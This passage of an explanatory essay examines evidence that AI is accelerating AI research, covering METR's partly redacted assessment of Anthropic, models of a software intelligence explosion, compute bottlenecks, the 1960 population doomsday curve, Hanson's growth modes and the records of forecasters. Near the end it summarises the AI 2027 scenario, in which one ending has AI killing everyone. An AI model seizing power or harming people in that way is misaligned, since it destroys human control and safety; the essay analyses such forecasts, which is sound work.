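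Even a large increase in researchers' output wouldn't speed up AI progress by the same amount, because researchers who work faster still have to wait for their experiments to run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up of labour as one where Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and losing them in exchange for staff who did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Mythos was that useful.

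These measures agree on the direction of the change but not on its size. In interviews, employees told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people and less by working entirely by itself, though there were signs that this would soon change.

### What Anthropic took out, and what its threshold requires

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The published version says that it omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than it should.

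Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster too, adding to the danger METR was worried about. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. That analysis would be useful, but if it left out the same evidence, it would be no easier to check.

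The redactions weaken some findings more than others. Outsiders can roughly compare the estimate of 1.9 with the scores of public models. They can't do much to check the 80% or METR's finding about bottlenecks, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind both. METR saw no sign that a lack of new algorithms, data or computing power would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. However, its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. Even without bottlenecks, progress could continue at a steady pace, because the pace won't rise further unless something pushes it up.

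The exact size of the speed-up matters to Anthropic because of a threshold in its safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI automation of research must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

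In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the factor just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

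Nobody can measure the difference between 1.97 and 2. When the plausible range is 1.3 to 3, a company that waits for proof that it has reached 2 could be well past 2 before acting.

### Two conditions for a self-sustaining loop

AI could double the pace of research once without speeding it up any further. A software intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to make the next one come proportionally faster. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) tried to work out from existing data whether this is likely.

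His model starts from the growth equation described in the last section, but he divides research into many tasks, all of which contribute to the result. AI can improve in two ways:

- *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- *Efficiency* is how much research AI gets done per unit of computing power, on the tasks it can do.

Improving only efficiency fails because people still have to do the remaining tasks, which limits how much research can speed up, however efficient the AI becomes. If research needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, AI that does 80% of them instantly makes it at most five times as fast, as with the partly automated job described earlier. If extra work on one task can partly make up for too little on another, the limit is higher, at about 62 times as fast with the value Tadepalli uses for this substitution.

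Improving only capability doesn't produce an explosion either, because it just spreads the AI over more tasks. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power to do the work of 1,000 more. If its AI learns to do every research task but becomes no more efficient, the company still has the equivalent of only 2,000 researchers. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and extra improvement in one can't make up for too little in the other.

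"Fast enough" means that each has a returns ratio above 1. For efficiency, this is the ratio defined in the last section, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07, barely above 1. If efficiency had grown 2.3-fold instead, the ratio would be 0.97, and the loop would gradually slow down.

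Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizon in three steps:

1. Since 2023, the length of task that AI can complete half of the time has doubled about every 131 days.
2. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power, which wouldn't be growing in a software explosion.
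3. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

The resulting capability ratio is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. With his other figures unchanged, the ratio would stay at or above 1 as long as the time horizon doubled at least once every fifteen months. The third step is the main concern because it assumes that real research tasks vary in length much as METR's test tasks do, even for tasks far longer than any AI has yet completed.

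Each of these inputs is uncertain, so Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the inputs at random from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, which would mean an explosion. In 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. In 7%, efficiency improved fast enough but capability didn't, and in another 7% neither did. He warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. It depends on the ranges he chose, and his data come from the past, not from current AI development.

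The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. The one Tadepalli considers most relevant tracks how much computing power a model needs to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. It is based on a small set of models over a short period. He combines it with three estimates of training efficiency, although that isn't quite the right input for his own model.

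The main result of METR's study is how fast test scores rise overall. The missing number can't be worked out from that, because scores can rise when models are more capable, when they are more efficient, or when Anthropic trains them with more computing power. Anthropic must know a good deal about its own efficiency gains, but it is unlikely to publish them in detail because it worries about giving rivals a road map.

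Other researchers have estimated the returns ratio for software from different fields. Tadepalli compares his result with those of Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill:

| Estimate | Field or method | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency against research staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | none given | 1–4 |
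| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

Most of the central values are above 1, which is some evidence for an explosion, but four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimate for language models, the most relevant field, supports an explosion most strongly. All of these estimates assume that the past relationship between research and progress will hold when AI does the research. If it doesn't, they could all be wrong in the same direction.

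Tadepalli's own estimate has this kind of problem. He measures research effort by the number of staff. If AI was already helping those staff, research effort grew faster than their number, and both of his ratios should be lower. The efficiency ratio is so close to 1 that even a modest correction would bring it below 1.

### Would a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers, but leaves out what they would need for experiments and for training new models. If a million AI researchers had to queue for the same computers, most of their ideas might go untested. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages, and the dispute about computing power is mainly about the second:

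1. Better AI supplies more research labour.
2. More research labour produces more research, even if computing power stays the same.
3. More research produces better AI.

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. Here it is the percentage by which a company would increase its computing power per researcher if researchers became 1% more expensive relative to computing power. An elasticity of zero means the company needs the two in fixed proportions. More of one input can make up for a shortage of the other only up to a point if the elasticity is below 1, but without limit if it is above 1.

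A simple formula shows how much depends on this. Let *L* be research labour and *C* computing power, both starting at 1, and let σ be the elasticity:

research effort = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If computing power stays at 1 and labour grows, research effort grows like this:

| Research labour | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1 | 1.82 | 4.3 |
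| 100 times | 1 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 2.00 | 266 |

When labour doubles, the last two columns are nearly the same. With a thousand times as much labour, one company has doubled its research effort and can't increase it further, while the other has multiplied it by 266.

In July 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from records of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so they could look at how far the companies had shifted towards it. Computing power and researchers were good substitutes in one of their two models but could hardly replace each other in the second.

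The models give different results because they measure computing power differently. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers, and companies respond by using a hundred times as much of it per researcher. If the total amount of computing power matters, the companies have responded strongly to the price, with an elasticity of 2.

But the same records would imply a different elasticity if researchers learn mainly from experiments on models nearly as large as the best ones, and these models now take a hundred times as much computing power to train. Each researcher would then have no more of these experiments than before. Each experiment would also cost ten times as much, since it needs a hundred times as much computing power at a tenth of the price. The companies would have kept the number of experiments per researcher the same despite a tenfold change in price,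 so the elasticity would be zero.

Which model is better depends on how well results from small experiments carry over to large AI systems. AI companies test many ideas on small systems first, which supports the first model. But some ideas may work only at large scale. Davidson points out that if much software progress comes from such ideas, it might slow down a lot once companies can no longer scale up training. Past data can't easily settle this, because the largest systems needed more computing power almost every year, and in a software explosion that growth would stop.

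METR's study gives some new evidence. According to Davidson, AI has sped up research labour while growth in computing power hasn't sped up, yet progress has roughly doubled. If the elasticity were close to zero, the extra labour should have made almost no difference. He concludes that the study rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks that he has seen economists make.

The study doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears later, which Davidson always found more plausible. In the formula above, where labour counts for half, an elasticity of 0.5 limits research effort to twice its starting level. If labour counted for nine tenths, the limit would be ten times the starting level, and doubling labour would bring a speed-up of about 1.8. A company in that position would see results much like Anthropic's this year and reach its limit a few years later, or sooner if AI labour grew quickly.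 Davidson therefore thinks the study makes an explosion moderately more likely but far from inevitable. He also expects progress to become two or three times faster if AI fully automates the research, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating after that.

### What sceptics would have to revise

An economist who believed that computing power was already the bottleneck could respond to METR by doubting that AI caused the speed-up. The 80% figure is a guess, most of the reasoning behind it is secret, and a method such as reinforcement learning could explain more of the speed-up than METR thinks. Davidson replies that the economist would still have to revise a different part of their view. If progress doubled without much extra research labour, the same amount of research must now produce more progress than before, which would strengthen the third stage of the loop instead of the first.

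His reply works only if progress really did speed up. A sceptic can doubt that it did, because METR got 1.1 with some choices of analysis and 1.4 with all developers' models. At 1.1, there would be very little to explain. But METR's estimates go up to 2.9, so a sceptic who relies on the lowest one needs a reason to prefer the choices behind it.

The speed-up may also be real and due to AI, but temporary. Tadepalli describes a model by Cunningham and Shetty in which AI research is like picking apples and AI can reach only up to a certain height. Because AI labour is abundant in the model, it should quickly pick whatever it can reach. A better AI system would then bring a burst of progress, followed by a slowdown until its successor could reach higher. METR's results over one year fit this picture as well as they fit a loop that keeps getting stronger. Researchers could tell the two apart if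 Anthropic went a long time without a better model to do its research, because the burst would fade while steady assistance would not.

In another paper, Cunningham and colleagues separate capability from efficiency, as Tadepalli does. They focus on directly measuring how strongly one quantity responds to another, instead of deriving this from assumptions about tasks. Tadepalli acknowledges that his approach needs more assumptions, but it can make better use of historical data. The direct approach would be safer if companies published the data it needs.

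The technologist Ramez Naam raises a more basic objection, that tests exaggerate what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's time horizon with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Real work is messier than test tasks, and Naam finds that AI can reliably complete only much shorter pieces of it. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly than those forecasts implied.

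Tadepalli's estimate of capability uses only the rate at which time horizons grow, so it would not change if every horizon were ten times too long. It would change if Naam is right about growth as well as length. Slower growth would lower the estimate, but growth would have to be more than three times slower to bring the ratio below 1.

Naam's data conflict with METR's study less than they seem to, because he measures how much AI can do by itself, while Anthropic's staff said AI mainly speeds up research by helping people. An assistant that can't be trusted with a week-long project can still save a researcher several hours a day. So Naam can accept that Anthropic's progress has doubled and still say that AI isn't close to replacing researchers, unless he also claims that AI must handle long projects alone before it can noticeably speed up research.

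He has also argued that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to produce an explosion. METR's factor of two compares the pace of progress in two periods, so it doesn't show how much of that gap has closed. The strength of the loop is how much each gain in capability adds to the pace, and the pace could have doubled because of a weak loop and a large rise in capability or a strong loop and a small rise.

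Naam says he uses little data from Anthropic because it hasn't released any as detailed as OpenAI's. So his best evidence about real work comes mostly from OpenAI, while METR's best evidence about the pace of progress comes from Anthropic. AI might be more useful at one company than at the other, or the two kinds of measurement might disagree even within a single company. Someone would have to make both measurements at the same company to find out which.

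## What do past growth and past forecasts teach about predicting an intelligence explosion?

METR's estimate covers about a year of progress at one company, which is very little data for forecasting an explosion. Some researchers have looked for patterns in much longer records, including two thousand years of population estimates and two million years of economic growth. Others have checked how many old technology forecasts came true.

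### The population curve that became infinite in 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in the journal *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Fruit flies in a jar multiply more slowly as the jar fills up. Von Foerster and his students argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might find better ways to feed and protect itself, and might therefore grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and got:

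N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

*N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. Because the power is close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the number of years left until 2026.87 halves. In the terms used earlier for AI capability, the returns exponent is about 2, so growth is singular. The year 2026.87 is 13 November 2026, also von Foerster's birthday, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026).

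The formula fitted the old estimates with a typical error of about 7%. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper estimated that its own prediction was accurate to within about ten years.

The formula gives these populations for the start of each year:

| Year | Formula | Actual population (approximate) | Annual growth the formula needs |
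|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |
| 2024 | 63 billion | 8.2 billion | 34% |

For three decades the world had more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern, writing in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says population fell behind the formula in about 1993. The small disagreement is unsurprising, since the actual and predicted populations were almost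 equal by then.

But the formula's central assumption, that the growth rate would keep rising, had failed long before. The growth rate of the world's population peaked at about 2.3% in 1963 and then fell. From about 1984, the formula required faster growth than the world had ever had. The population stayed above the formula's prediction for another ten years only because it had grown so unusually fast in the 1960s. Anyone who checked the formula only against the total population would have found it accurate for thirty years after the growth rate began to fall.

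In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says of von Foerster, "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." The demographer Dean Spears explains that the population had boomed mainly because fewer children were dying, not because people were having many more of them. Death rates can only fall so far, and families tend to have fewer children once most of them survive. Spears adds that population specialists already knew this in 1960.

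Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* two years after the forecast that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability" (quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026). The forecast did prove unreliable, but it took much longer to fail than Dorn expected. Other critics pointed out that a population can't double in less time than a pregnancy takes, which rules out infinite growth. But the formula's doubling time didn't fall to nine months until 2025, when it gave a population of about 120 billion. Knowing this limit would therefore have told a forecaster almost nothing about where growth would slow down.

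The paper gave the date a margin of error of five and a half years, which covered only the uncertainty in fitting this particular formula. *End of the world in 2026?*, which provides an interactive version of the curve, notes that a slightly different power with a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well. The choice of formula also guaranteed a doomsday, because fitting a hyperbola to accelerating data always gives a date for infinity, whether or not anything special will happen then. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) summarises an article by the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, who says that how a model is built limits the results it can give.

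The human population's failure to grow explosively doesn't show that AI can't. In an essay on von Foerster (SSC Podcast, 2019), the writer Scott Alexander treats the old population curve as a feedback loop in which more people produced better technology and better technology supported more people. The second link broke when greater wealth stopped leading families to have more children. AI could restore that link, since a company that earns more money can buy more computers and run more AI researchers on them. Whether that would be enough for explosive growth depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and on the bottlenecks discussed earlier, and a population curve contains no information about either.

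Von Foerster and his students thought doomsday could be avoided. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady, and calculated that it would have to halve the birth rate. The birth rate today is slightly under half what it was in 1960. Governments tried to force it down, with forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, but Spears thinks it would probably have fallen without these policies. So the prediction failed mostly because millions of families made their own decisions, for reasons unrelated to the forecast.

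### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson also looked for acceleration in the distant past, but he fitted a series of exponential curves instead of a single hyperbola. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) uses estimates of world product (everything the world's people produce) going back two million years. Nobody recorded world product for most of that time, so those estimates are based on population, assuming that most people lived near subsistence.

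He found that the economy had grown at a roughly steady rate for very long periods, with rare changes to a much faster rate:

| Mode | Time for the economy to double | When it became the main source of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging ("hunting") | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |
| The next mode, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | unknown |

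The last row comes from assuming that the next speed-up will be as large as an earlier one. The economy doubled about 246 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson took a third figure from the growth of animal brains before humans appeared. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year if nothing stopped it.

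In Hanson's model, industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is what the world economy approaches as industry gradually replaces the older economy. The world economy has never doubled that fast. The model implies that it should have been doubling about every 13 years in the early twenty-first century. David Roodman, who has modelled long-run growth himself, reports that the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. Growth since Hanson wrote has therefore been slower than his preferred model predicted.

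Hanson tried a second model with four modes, which added the exponential curves together. It fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. But the extra mode makes some of the earlier speed-ups smaller, so the next mode's doubling time could be anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. Two models that fit two million years of data almost equally well can therefore give doubling times for the next mode that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

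He also tested both models using only data up to 1900. The four-mode model predicted that the economy would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode model predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the arrival of industry forty years too late. Its estimate of industry's eventual growth rate, however, was almost exactly the same as with the full data. Hanson concluded that such models are less reliable about timing than about growth rates.

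A harder test is to imagine a forecaster in 1700 who knew only about foraging and farming. If she assumed another 246-fold speed-up, she would expect a doubling time of about 3.7 years. This is too short, but it is within a factor of about five of the truth, much closer than if she had expected farming to go on forever. If she also assumed that farming would last through as many doublings as foraging had, about nine, she would expect the change around the year 3200, more than a thousand years too late.

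Hanson's dates for the next mode have the same weakness. They range from 1976 to 2120, depending on what he assumed would stay the same between modes. In the May 2000 version of his paper, he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century. In the abstract of a December revision, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" one might come.

He was bolder in 2008. Econlib (2008) quotes his forecast that growth would speed up by between 60- and 250-fold, so that an economy that now doubles in about 15 years would soon double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. A week to a month fits the 6.3-year doubling time from his earlier paper, which the economy hasn't reached. In the same article, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he said that machine intelligence of at least human level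 could bring about the next growth mode.

The pattern has only two transitions, so it is unclear how much anyone should rely on it. Brian Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, suspects that people call these events "phase shifts" to persuade themselves that a simple law explains them. The forecaster Ege Erdil answers that nobody can assume present growth will continue forever either, and that any forecast needs some model. Both are right. Erdil's answer is a good reason to take another transition seriously, but not to trust a figure of two weeks.

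The historical data are poor. In a discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, one contributor finds it plausible that population figures for AD 1 are wrong by a factor of two or more, and a factor of two equals nine centuries of growth in Hanson's farming era. Errors like this make it hard to tell whether growth moved through a series of steady modes or accelerated continuously. A modeller in the same discussion doubts that fancy mathematics gives more insight here than "hand-wavy verbal debate". AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent slowdown. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* argues that even someone who distrusts every detailed explanation should give explosive growth some probability, because growth has sped up a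 great deal before.

### The outside view and the inside view

Hanson was taking what forecasters call the *outside view*, which means predicting a case from the record of similar cases. The *inside view* means predicting it from the causes at work in that case.

The outside view often works better in everyday life. In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. On average they expected to take 34 days but took 56. They would have predicted better by ignoring their detailed plans and asking how long other students had taken.

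Hanson thinks people who forecast AI make the students' mistake. They enjoy showing off their inside knowledge and explain why this case is an exception, as investors did when they said the old rules didn't apply to internet companies. He expected people to say the same about the next great change in growth.

In his main reply, *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that the outside view works for predicting when a student will finish a thesis because thousands of students have written one, and whatever delayed them will delay the next. But the past record can mislead if the causes are changing. He thinks forecasters should then reason from the causes but claim very little. They might say that AI able to improve AI would change growth enormously, but not that the economy will double every two weeks.

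He also complained that people can choose whichever set of past cases suits them, which he called "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* gives an example in which two people both took the outside view. Hanson grouped the intelligence explosion with farming and industry, and predicted a huge acceleration. Another writer grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had always been false, and dismissed it. Yudkowsky suggests describing the past events without their labels and asking what they imply. For example, people began to plant seeds ten thousand years ago, and the population grew faster. It's hard to see what this implies about a program that improves programs.

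Von Foerster's curve is a good test of the two methods, and at first it seems to favor Yudkowsky's method of reasoning from causes. The curve used two thousand years of data and failed because the causes of population growth changed. Demographers who knew why populations grow saw this coming. But the biologist Paul Ehrlich also reasoned from causes when he predicted mass famines in 1968, and he was wrong because he underestimated how much more food farmers would grow. Reasoning from causes helps when a forecaster has found the ones that matter, but Ehrlich was as sure as the demographers that he had found them.

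Weak claims are also difficult to test. "Growth will change enormously" gives no date or number, so almost no outcome could refute it. To show that the weak inside view works, someone would have to collect many old predictions of this kind and compare them with the alternatives, which nobody has done. Yudkowsky's best-known claim in his debate with Hanson, that one project could outrun all the others, doesn't seem weak, so by his own rule he should have held it only tentatively.

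So neither method can supply a date. Hanson's record suggests that today's growth rate may not last, but Yudkowsky's objection is a reason not to estimate the size of the next change from the last two. Both expected growth far faster than today's. They disagreed most about whether it would start in one place or many, and Hanson's data can't settle that because it covers only the whole world's output.

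### Dated predictions about AI

I. J. Good thought in 1965 that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In the same year, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took thirty-nine.

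Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI, and more than a third of those 95 put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. This held for both old and new predictions.

The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as everybody else's, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts found in 2016 that the database didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person made their prediction, and they agreed with her correction. Many people had quoted the finding by then. It may still be true, but the paper's data don't show it.

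The clustering at twenty years is better evidence. It suggests that people weren't basing their dates on anything that changed between 1960 and 2010, but it doesn't show that all the dates were wrong. A prediction made in 2010 of AI in twenty years is for 2030, and if people keep predicting AI in twenty years, the prediction they make twenty years before it arrives will be right.

### The records of professional futurists

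Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009 and 2019 in a 1999 book. He later graded 147 of his 2009 predictions and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Armstrong then asked volunteers to grade 172 statements from the book, and about 42% of their assessments were "true" or "weakly true". When volunteers graded the 2019 predictions, the share fell to about a quarter, so Kurzweil did worse at twenty years than at ten.

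Whether 42% is a good score depends on how difficult the predictions were. It would be poor for easy predictions, such as that people will still use umbrellas in ten years, but impressive for a list of inventions that nobody else expected. The gap between Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers' also shows how much the score depends on the grader when predictions are vaguely worded.

Other studies have similar results. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. A panel that graded the list for Richard Albright in 2002 judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Albright thought those forecasts did better because the technologies followed steady trends in cost and performance. In 2022 Arb Research graded predictions by three science-fiction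 writers and found that a little under half of Isaac Asimov's and Arthur C. Clarke's clear predictions had come true, and far fewer of Robert Heinlein's.

Albright's result is mildly encouraging for anyone who extrapolates trends in AI, because forecasters did best in fields like AI. But it covers a period in which the trend in computing held, so it can't show how well they would have done if computers had begun to design computers halfway through.

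Luke Muehlhauser looked for better evidence in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. He mainly found that it is hard to learn much from them, because forecasters often worded their predictions too loosely to judge and rarely said how confident they were. There was also usually no simple rule, such as "nothing will change", to compare the forecasts with. So hardly anyone has properly measured how well people forecast over decades, and the study doesn't show that they do it badly.

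### Experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with several of these problems by asking people for the probabilities of precisely defined events. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts over roughly two decades. Most concerned politics and economics over the next few years. The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

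Tetlock and colleagues later checked some 25-year forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, about things that change slowly. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can help over decades on some questions, but the researchers could find out which ones only by waiting.

In the 2010s Tetlock identified *superforecasters*, people who were consistently among the most accurate in large forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which he co-founded, brought 89 of them together with 80 experts for a tournament between June and October 2022. They gave probabilities for disasters up to 2100 and for many nearer events whose outcomes would show who had been accurate. In 2025 the institute scored the 38 questions that had been settled and found that the experts and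 superforecasters had done about equally well overall.

Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress. Four questions covered progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters had given the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%.

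These four misses are weaker evidence than they look, because they aren't independent. All of them depended on how quickly language models would improve, so they were more like one large surprise than four. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But it wasn't the only surprise. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had paid for forecasts of scores on two of the same tests. For a set of difficult mathematics problems, the forecasters expected the best score in June 2022 to be about 13%, but it was 50%.

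### Too bold, then too cautious

Early and recent forecasts of AI predicted different things, so their opposite errors don't show that people went from expecting too much of AI to expecting too little. Good and Simon predicted machines that could do everything people do. The recent forecasts predicted scores on particular tests, and once a test becomes well known, companies work hard to do well on it. AI can go from 7% to 50% on a set of mathematics problems without becoming much better at running an office.

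Some recent predictions about work have been as bold as the old ones. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists, who do much besides reading scans. Moving every AI date earlier to correct for the recent errors would have helped with forecasts about the Olympiad but led to bad ones about radiologists' jobs.

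The work that would drive an intelligence explosion falls somewhere between taking a test and running a hospital department. Writing a program that trains a model faster is much like a test, because a computer can check the result. Choosing which research to pursue for a year is more like running the department. Forecasters may therefore expect progress too late on the first and too early on the second, and shifting both forecasts in the same direction would make one of these errors worse.

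### Why good short-range forecasters may not help

The people who have predicted AI best over the last few years may not be reliable guides to the next twenty. Nearly all the scored questions come from a period when people did most of the AI research. Someone can be very good at predicting progress under those conditions and still know nothing about what happens when AI does the research instead.

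Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that growth will change completely. One forecaster says 2% every year, and another says such a change is impossible. There is an 82% chance that nothing happens for ten years, in which case the second forecaster will score better even though the first gave the correct probability. A longer contest would eventually show that the second forecaster was wrong, but only after the change that people wanted to predict had already happened.

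In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the experts gave it 3%. The institute had hoped that accuracy on questions about the nearer future would help show whom to believe. But the people who were more accurate on those questions didn't hold clearly different views about extinction from those who were less accurate.

Von Foerster would have done very well in a contest of this kind. For about thirty years his formula predicted the world's population better than most experts did, so a careful judge comparing scores in 1985 would have trusted him over the demographers. The demographers understood population growth better, but to see that, the judge would have had to ask why fewer children were being born instead of looking at the total population.

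## How confident should forecasts of the period after takeoff be?

The best-known recent forecast of an intelligence explosion, *AI 2027*, is written as a story. Published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, it describes month by month how AI takes over coding at a leading company, becomes superintelligent before the end of 2027, and automates the whole economy within another year or two. It has two endings, depending on what governments do. In one, AI kills everyone. In the other, people keep control of AI, but fewer than a hundred technology owners and American officials hold most of the power.

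*AI 2027* describes events moving faster than its authors expected. Scott Alexander, one of them, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working. The others' medians were later still. Alexander suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about a one in five chance of events moving at least that fast. That figure covers only speed. The story also describes what particular companies and countries do and who ends up in charge, so the chance of the whole story coming true was much lower.

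### How people build a takeoff forecast

To forecast the takeoff in *AI 2027*, the forecasters listed milestones, such as an AI that codes better than any person and an AI that does AI research better than any person. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), they then estimated how long people alone would take to get from each milestone to the next, and how many times faster AI would make the research at each of the two milestones. A simulation filled in the speedups in between.

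If people alone would need four years to get from one milestone to the next, and AI makes research eight times faster on average, getting there takes six months. If AI makes research only four times faster, it takes a year. Nobody can measure either number in advance, because the AI systems that would do the work don't exist yet.

In December 2025 the group replaced this with a more detailed model, which has three stages:

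1. *Automating coding.* AI becomes able to replace a company's entire coding staff. The model extends the trend in METR's time horizon, with adjustments, until it reaches whatever length the forecaster thinks this would require.
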